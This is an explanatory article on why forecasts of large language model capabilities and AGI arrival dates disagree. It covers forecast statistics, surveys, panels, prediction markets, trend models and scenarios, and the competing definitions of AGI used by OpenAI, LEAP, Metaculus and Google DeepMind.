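# Why Forecasts of Large Language Model Capabilities Disagree

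## Language models and the ways people forecast them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions, reason and act. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many people publish forecasts of what these systems will be able to do, and especially of when they will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which AI is as capable as people across most cognitive work. Some forecasters expect AI to be far beyond human ability in 2027, while others expect human-level AI only after 2050. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different opinions about the technology, and partly because they use different methods and express their answers in different ways.

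### How language models work

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the first stage of training as guessing, checking and updating. For the sentence "Mary had a little lamb", the model starts with "Mary" and computes how likely various words are to come next. The training program compares this output with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to give "had" a higher probability. It then moves on to the third word, and so on through enormous quantities of text. To predict text well, a model has to learn much of what the text is about. For example, it cannot reliably complete a sentence about who played Rose in *Titanic* without somehow storing that fact.

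A model with only this first training does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They reward answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can verify as correct. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps most on problems whose answers can be checked this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

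Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. By the same report's estimate, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Forecasters care about compute because models have tended to improve in a fairly regular way as it has grown, and because it is easier to project than ability.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report these scores as if they were capabilities. A model's score can differ from its capability, for instance when test questions have leaked into its training data. A recurring measure in forecasts is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task,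 measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours. The agent itself may take far less time than the expert, or more.

By late 2026 the best models do a great deal of expert work at a computer, but unevenly. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers only intellectual tasks at a computer and so leaves out most whole jobs. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, but that Epoch would have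 rejected or sent back all of their work if a human had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and again found none that met the employee standard. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

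### How a forecast is expressed

Every forecast has a target, the event whose date or probability it gives. A careful forecast also has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. "AI will do most office work by 2035" has a target but no criteria, because "most" and "do" are undefined. The simplest forecast with such criteria gives the probability that the event will happen by a certain date, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2031.

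A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible date has given a distribution. Suppose that in late 2026 someone spreads the chances of AI first passing a certain well-defined test as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance of the event in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 30% | 30% |
| 2032–2036 | 18% | 48% |
| 2037–2041 | 12% | 60% |
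| 2042–2046 | 8% | 68% |
| 2047–2051 | 6% | 74% |
| Later or never | 26% | |

The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total is 48% at the end of 2036 and, if the next 12 points are spread evenly over their five years, passes 50% during 2037. The mode is the single most likely date, and the most likely five-year period is the first, 2027–2031. The mode therefore comes at least six years before the median in the same forecast. They differ because the event cannot come earlier than now but can come very late, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later without moving the mode. Someone who hears only the mode may think the forecaster expects the event by then, although this forecaster gives a 70% chance that it will *not* come by 2031. The forecast has no average date, because some of the probability may be on the event never happening.

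Forecasters often summarize a distribution with a few percentiles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made that January of the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. These percentiles imply a 60% chance of a time horizon between about 15 and 40 hours, and a 20% chance of a longer one. (The date is fixed here and the quantity varies, which is the reverse of the table.) By early March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

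A group's "median" forecast usually means the middle member's answer. Readers can easily forget that each member may be very unsure, or that the members' answers may be far apart.

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption is true, and people who repeat the number tend to leave the assumption out. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's answers as 80% and 2050, with a quarter of the conditional probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. The 2050 median assumes that the event happens this century. If the group's figures are treated as one person's, the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8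 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. The unconditional median therefore lies between those years, perhaps seven or eight years after 2050.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because an event with a 10% chance will sometimes occur. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's chance of rain is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

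A common way to score a forecast rewards both honesty and sharpness. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound more confident raises the expected score to 0.25.

### Six kinds of forecast

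Surveys of researchers gather forecasts from the largest number of people with first-hand knowledge of the field. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research project that has sent questionnaires to thousands of researchers who have published AI papers. Respondents estimate either the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability will reach a given level, and AI Impacts combines the answers into a single estimate for the field. But building AI systems and forecasting them are different skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that in 2022 the respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but models could do so by 2024 at the latest.

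A standing expert panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Panelists give probabilities and distributions over dates. Because the membership is stable, the institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. For example, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

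A panel has no neutral judge for vague or distant events, so LEAP uses the panel's own later opinion to settle them. This can make it unclear what the numbers mean. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and it presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the rest something slower, would give "rapid" a zero chance of winning that vote. The institute revised its report after critics objected, according to the discussion beneath its *Introducing LEAP*.

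Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are open to almost anyone. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities or distributions, and the site combines them and scores users on their accuracy. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Both give a running forecast that moves within days of a new model's release. Their weakness is that they can only forecast events that someone can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, argues that this requirement narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the dates earlier. A checkable definition need not always make them earlier. 80,000 Hours complains that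 one Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it ignores long projects and new scientific insight.

Research groups and individual analysts build quantitative models that turn explicit assumptions into a date or a distribution over dates. The simplest models extend a measured trend, such as growth in compute or in time horizons. More elaborate ones start with a guess at how much compute human-level AI would need, often based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The modeller then projects chip prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods to find the year when developers could afford that much compute. Cotra built the most influential model of this type in 2020, and Tom Davidson later extended the approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research.

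Such models are useful because critics can see and change each assumption, but the forecasts can shift greatly when they do. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose the compute requirement is a thousand times higher than the modeller assumed. The forecast date would then be a little over four years later if affordable compute grows fivefold a year, but about twenty years later if it doubles every two years.

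A written scenario describes how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows one path from the systems of that time to AI that automates AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stagnation to acceleration. A scenario can show how one development would lead to another, which a date alone cannot do. But adding detail makes a scenario less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 35%. 80,000 Hours reports that a forecast from the same project as *AI 2027* gave only about a 25% chance that AI would outdo human programmers in 2027, so the scenario is not a flat prediction.

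Public statements by executives and critics get the most attention and usually have the least structure. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that language models can reach human level, has said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Such remarks are nearly impossible to score because "could" is consistent with a probability of 5% or 90%, and without resolution criteria both sides can later say they were right. Executives also have money at stake, but 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to dismiss them for that reason, because they see the next systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Some critics are more precise. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures from inside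 OpenAI and Google to argue that popular extrapolations overstate, by a factor of 30 or more, the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

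## The range of forecasts and when two of them conflict

Forecasts current in late 2026 put AI at or above human level anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest dates mostly come from people who expect AI to take over AI research soon. One such group is the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which roughly means that a company forced to choose would take AI researchers over the world's best human ones. It also forecasts when "top-expert-dominating AI" will beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, came to a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Three days later Patel published *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview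 with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen.

Heads of AI companies also give early dates, usually without probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the first report from the LEAP panel, reports that they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an essay on whether anyone will be able to score that prediction.

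The later dates come from surveys and sceptics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report when 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts in October 2023, expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic and computer scientist at Princeton, gives no date for AGI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI will change work as earlier technologies did, unless something like AI improving itself breaks the pattern. The Metaculus figure below is from a copy of the site's pages saved by Longterm Wiki.

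| Source | Date made | Target | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
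| *State of AI Report*, in Lee | Oct 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None stated |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Company heads, in Wladawsky-Berger | By late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus, in Longterm Wiki | By Apr 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | Median August 2032 | None |
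| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2047 | Median assumes it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | Median assumes it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Nothing disrupts science |
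| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer | None stated |
| Narayanan | Jul 2026 | Sudden loss of all jobs after a laboratory milestone | Will not happen | None stated |

Several of the forecasts in this table give no probability, and hardly any two have the same target. The dates also don't show how widely members of each group disagree. The oldest forecast was made more than two years before most of the others.

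### How the forecasts have moved since 2020

The main forecast series have moved earlier since 2020, mostly in sudden jumps. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was 2060 in 2020, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026), and was still mid-2057 around June 2022. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was October 2031, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported at the time.

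The date has barely moved since. JLW Newsletter puts it at 2032–33 for most of 2025 and at 2031 in February 2026, about a year earlier than the date in the saved copy. AI improved enormously over those three years, but the date would hold steady if users had already assumed roughly that much progress. The expected wait shrank from about eight years to about six.

Forecasts in surveys of researchers jumped over much the same period. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the two sets of questions as nearly identical, so a change of wording cannot explain the thirteen-year shift, though a change in who answered might explain some of it.

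LEAP began only in 2025 and has no comparable series of forecast dates for AGI, but it does show how individual panelists changed their forecasts of AI's overall impact. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected impact rose slightly, but 15% of those who answered both times raised theirs by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

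The latest jump came in the autumn of 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, then saw an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November every forecaster in the group expected one in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

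Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He also cites METR's estimate, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence for an early date, and both lose some support if METR is wrong. The LEAP panel answered about six months before METR published, so some of the difference between its dates and the November ones may reflect new information, but nobody can tell how much until the panel answers the question again.

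### What the LEAP dates mean

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents LEAP as a response to "clashing narratives around AI" and a lack of systematic work on what different groups believe. Each month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and analyses the reasons panelists give. The AGI question was part of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI, roughly, as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

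To turn the median expert's answers (an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2050) into an unconditional median, multiply the two parts:

chance by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

For the left side to equal 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The true curve probably rises a little faster just after 2050 than just before 2065, which would make the date slightly earlier.

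The result depends a good deal on the 80%. With the same conditional dates, a 90% chance of AGI this century would give an unconditional median of about 2053, and a 70% chance would give one of about 2063. If the chance were below 50%, the median would not fall this century, however early the conditional dates.

This arithmetic treats the panel's answers as if they belonged to one person. But the expert with the middle answer to one question need not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose that a panel has only three members, who answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

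| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 30%. If A and C swap their answers to the second question but not the first, that median becomes 50%, even though the median for each question stays the same. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if ranking the experts by how confident they are that AGI will come produces the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. This seems likely to be roughly true of a real panel, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

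### Testing for a conflict

Two forecasts conflict if one person could not sensibly hold both at the same time. Judging this involves comparing their targets, their assumptions and the kind of statistic each reports. If all three match, the forecasts conflict only if no single set of probabilities could fit both. The dates of the forecasts also matter. Patel's views from early and late 2026 are incompatible, but they reflect a change of mind rather than a conflict.

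The *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" may not conflict with LEAP's 2050. Lee notes that Benaich gives no definition of AGI, so we can't tell whether the two forecasts are about the same thing. Some people already describe the best current models as almost AGI. Someone using a definition that loose could expect AGI in 2027 and still accept everything the LEAP experts said.

Narayanan and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan says that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". Lifland and colleagues at the project give a substantial chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both would be right if AI became able to do every office job but companies took many years to adopt it. The two sides may still disagree about how fast companies would adopt it.

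Categorical predictions also need careful comparison. One person might say language models will never reach human level, which is close to LeCun's view, while another expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel does. Both predictions could come true if another kind of AI matched the experts by then, because the first is about a method and the second is about a result. They conflict only if the second person expects language models in particular to do it.

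"Never" taken literally means a probability of zero, so it conflicts with a forecast of even a 10% chance by 2030. A single success would refute "never", but if the capability has not arrived by 2030, that refutes only the date. People who say "never" can weaken the claim after a success by deciding that the system was not really a language model, for example because it used other software to check its work. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance which additions would stop a system from counting as a language model.

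Assumptions can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year *if development does not slow*. The LEAP experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%), with no such condition. Superintelligence would count as AGI, so one person could hold both views only if they put the chance that development will not slow at about 60% or less. At 60%, superintelligence within a year would have an overall probability of at least 20%, which would account for the entire LEAP figure and leave no chance of AGI arriving in the following twelve years. At 50%, about three percentage points would remain for those years.

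The two forecasts are logically compatible, but hardly anyone could believe both. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that a company builds superintelligence but doesn't sell it, since LEAP requires a system that people can buy. Otherwise, Christiano and the typical LEAP expert disagree, or at least did when the panel answered.

Mistaking one statistic for another is probably the easiest error to make, and the best-known example is the misreading of *AI 2027*. Its scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in 2027. That was its modal year, the single most likely one, and its medians were somewhat later, but many readers assumed that 2027 was meant as more likely than not. A related forecast gave about a 25% chance of AI outdoing human programmers in 2027. A 25% chance is easily enough to make one year likelier than any other, even though it leaves a 75% chance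 that the event doesn't happen that year.

The confusion makes it hard to follow how the group's views have changed. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast of an even chance before 2029 could look like a delay to anyone who remembered "2027", but the first date is a median and the second is a mode, and they are for somewhat different milestones. The full title of the November update says the intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in ability that might follow once AI does AI research, looks set for 2027 "after all". This forecast is stronger than the original, although "after all" suggests a return to it, because the group now thinks the key milestone is more likely than not to arrive that year.

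A percentile of a combined forecast can also be mistaken for a percentage of forecasters. JLW Newsletter reports that the 25th percentile on Metaculus had fallen to 2027 and takes this to mean that one in four forecasters expected AGI by then. It means that users collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, which could be true even if every user gave it a 25% chance and none expected it.

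*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, and someone who thinks the discovery 55% likely might well say that they expect it. But the groups do disagree. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the typical member of staff gives the discovery a probability above 50% and the typical US adult does not.

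Similar dates can also hide a disagreement. AI Impacts' 2047 and LEAP's 2050 are close, but the first is for machines that do *every* task, including physical ones, and the second is for non-physical work only. Any machine that meets the first standard should meet the second, apart from LEAP's requirement that it be on sale, so HLMI should not arrive before LEAP's kind of AGI. Yet in 2023, when AI was much weaker, AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, about ten years before the LEAP experts' unconditional date of 2057 for the easier target.

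Part of the gap may arise because AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, while LEAP reports the median answer. If five people give 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% for some year, the average is 41% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that switching to medians would change the combined forecast a lot, but expresses very little confidence that this would be an improvement. The AI Impacts survey also assumes that nothing disrupts science, and the wording of its questions strongly affects the forecast dates.

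The forecasts of AI Impacts' respondents conflict more clearly with those of a younger group, whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as, roughly, junior AI professionals. Half of that group expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. If both groups understood the term in the same way, the younger group's typical date was about seventeen years earlier. The younger group was also unusually worried about AI, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

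The LEAP panel provides an even clearer example of conflicting forecasts, because its members answered the same question at the same time. In 2025 the institute asked for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Sarma and colleagues shorten the event to AI "solving" such a problem, which is harder than helping to solve one, so comparing their version with another forecast could suggest a conflict where there is none. Within the panel, though, the target, date and statistic were identical, so no one could hold both views. OpenAI's models solved one of the problems in 2026.

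## Different definitions of AGI

The term "AGI" is older than language models and has never had one agreed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for the title of a book. Some definitions forecasters use today describe the work an AI can do, while others list tests it must pass or specify an effect on the economy. Changing the definition can move a forecast by years, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same.

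### The work an AI can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay for. An AI that could do 60% of the tasks in every job, but no job from start to finish, would meet the definition only if we count tasks rather than jobs. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) infers that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021.

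OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a very different measure, which would count an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues mention this measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) but object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

LEAP's definition is much more exact. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a commercially available AI system must meet two conditions:

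- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The first condition is strict because it covers every occupation, so an AI that failed in just one would not be AGI. But the AI can still be unable to do a tenth of the tasks in each job, and those may be the tasks for which employers most need a person. The second condition is fairly loose. If a professional costs $60 an hour, the AI can cost up to $300 for the same work, which few employers would pay unless it was much faster or better. AGI by this definition could therefore exist for some time without replacing many people.

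A footnote to the institute's post instead defines AGI as arriving when an AI on the market beats "the top human performance" at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. Neither definition is easier to meet in every case, since a system that beat the best humans at fifty times their cost would meet only the footnote's definition, while a cheap system at the 95th percentile would meet only the two-part one. The post gives the two-part definition next to the 2050 median, so panelists probably based their forecasts on it, but the post doesn't explain the mismatch.

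Other forecasts use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, for example, also forecasts the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone that concerns programming. A shared abbreviation can also cause confusion. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, using the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They then apply this definition to AI Impacts' results, although AI Impacts asked about machines that do *every* task *better* than people.

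### Tests an AI can pass

Metaculus defines AGI by lists of tests because it needs rules that its administrators can apply. It has a "weakly general" definition and a stronger one. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes the weak criteria, and the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the strong ones.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
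| Conversation | Convince judges that it is the human, in a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world | Average 90% on a wide-ranging question set, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt |
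| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

A single unified system must pass all four tests in its column. For the strong version, Metaculus would also accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

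In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the weak version of AGI and November 2030 for the strong version. By early December, the median for the strong version, on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was April 2030, compared with August 2032 in the spring.

The weak version was still forecast to be nearly a year away, although the best models could surely manage SAT mathematics by then. Some of the remaining obstacles are in the rules. The system's training data can't include ten or more SAT exams, which is hard for outsiders to check because developers rarely publish their data. Judges in a Turing test could also identify a commercial model as a machine by asking for something that its developer forbids. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to build a suitable system and run the tests.

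Hendrycks and colleagues start from tests of human intelligence instead. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Their version has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They scored two models that are now old:

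| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

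Hendrycks and colleagues' test measures AI against an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so solving a famous open problem would not raise its mathematics score. The test also leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge. The researchers describe their target as "human-level" AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI that could replace the workforce, and don't claim that the score predicts automation.

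The total depends heavily on how the domain scores are combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories would still earn nine points from those two domains, and doubts that a system with no lasting memory should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to averaging. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The choice would greatly affect any extrapolation from these results. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% around the start of 2029, while a line through the scores for storing memories stays at zero.

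The definition is also unclear about initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude autonomous action but don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. An AI might answer every question a person asks and still be unable to run a project alone.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with levels:

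| Level | Performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Artificial superintelligence | Better than all humans |

The percentiles compare the AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is measured against that of literate, fluent English speakers. The range of tasks must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at level 1.

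Other definitions of AGI fall at different levels. Morris and colleagues put the one in OpenAI's charter at level 4 and think level 2 fits many older definitions. LEAP's use of the 90th percentile is closest to level 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and expects the first such system to already be superhuman at many of them. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms large groups of human experts, which is harder than outperforming any one person.

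Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose their own list of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They would compare AI with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults are easier to match than the skilled adults in "Levels of AGI" or the top tenth of professionals in LEAP. The framework profiles an AI system's strengths and weaknesses but sets no pass mark for AGI.

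### Economic effects and the three stages

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on the world rather than its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. If the world economy now grows by about 3% a year, it would then grow by about 30% a year, and output would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

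AGI might not be transformative in this sense. Metaculus asks how fast the world economy will grow five years after AGI, and the median answer in October was 7.4% a year. Growth that fast would be extraordinary, but it is only about two and a half times the usual rate. Just 35 people had answered, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages at which a forecast may aim:

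- A capability exists. Some AI system has the ability for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- People deploy it widely, in common products or ordinary work.
- Society measurably changes, for instance in productivity, employment or national security.

Google DeepMind's levels concern the first stage, and Morris and colleagues, who proposed them, explicitly say that a demonstration is enough. LEAP's definition falls between the first and second stages because the system must be available to buy at a capped price, but nobody has to use it. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage.

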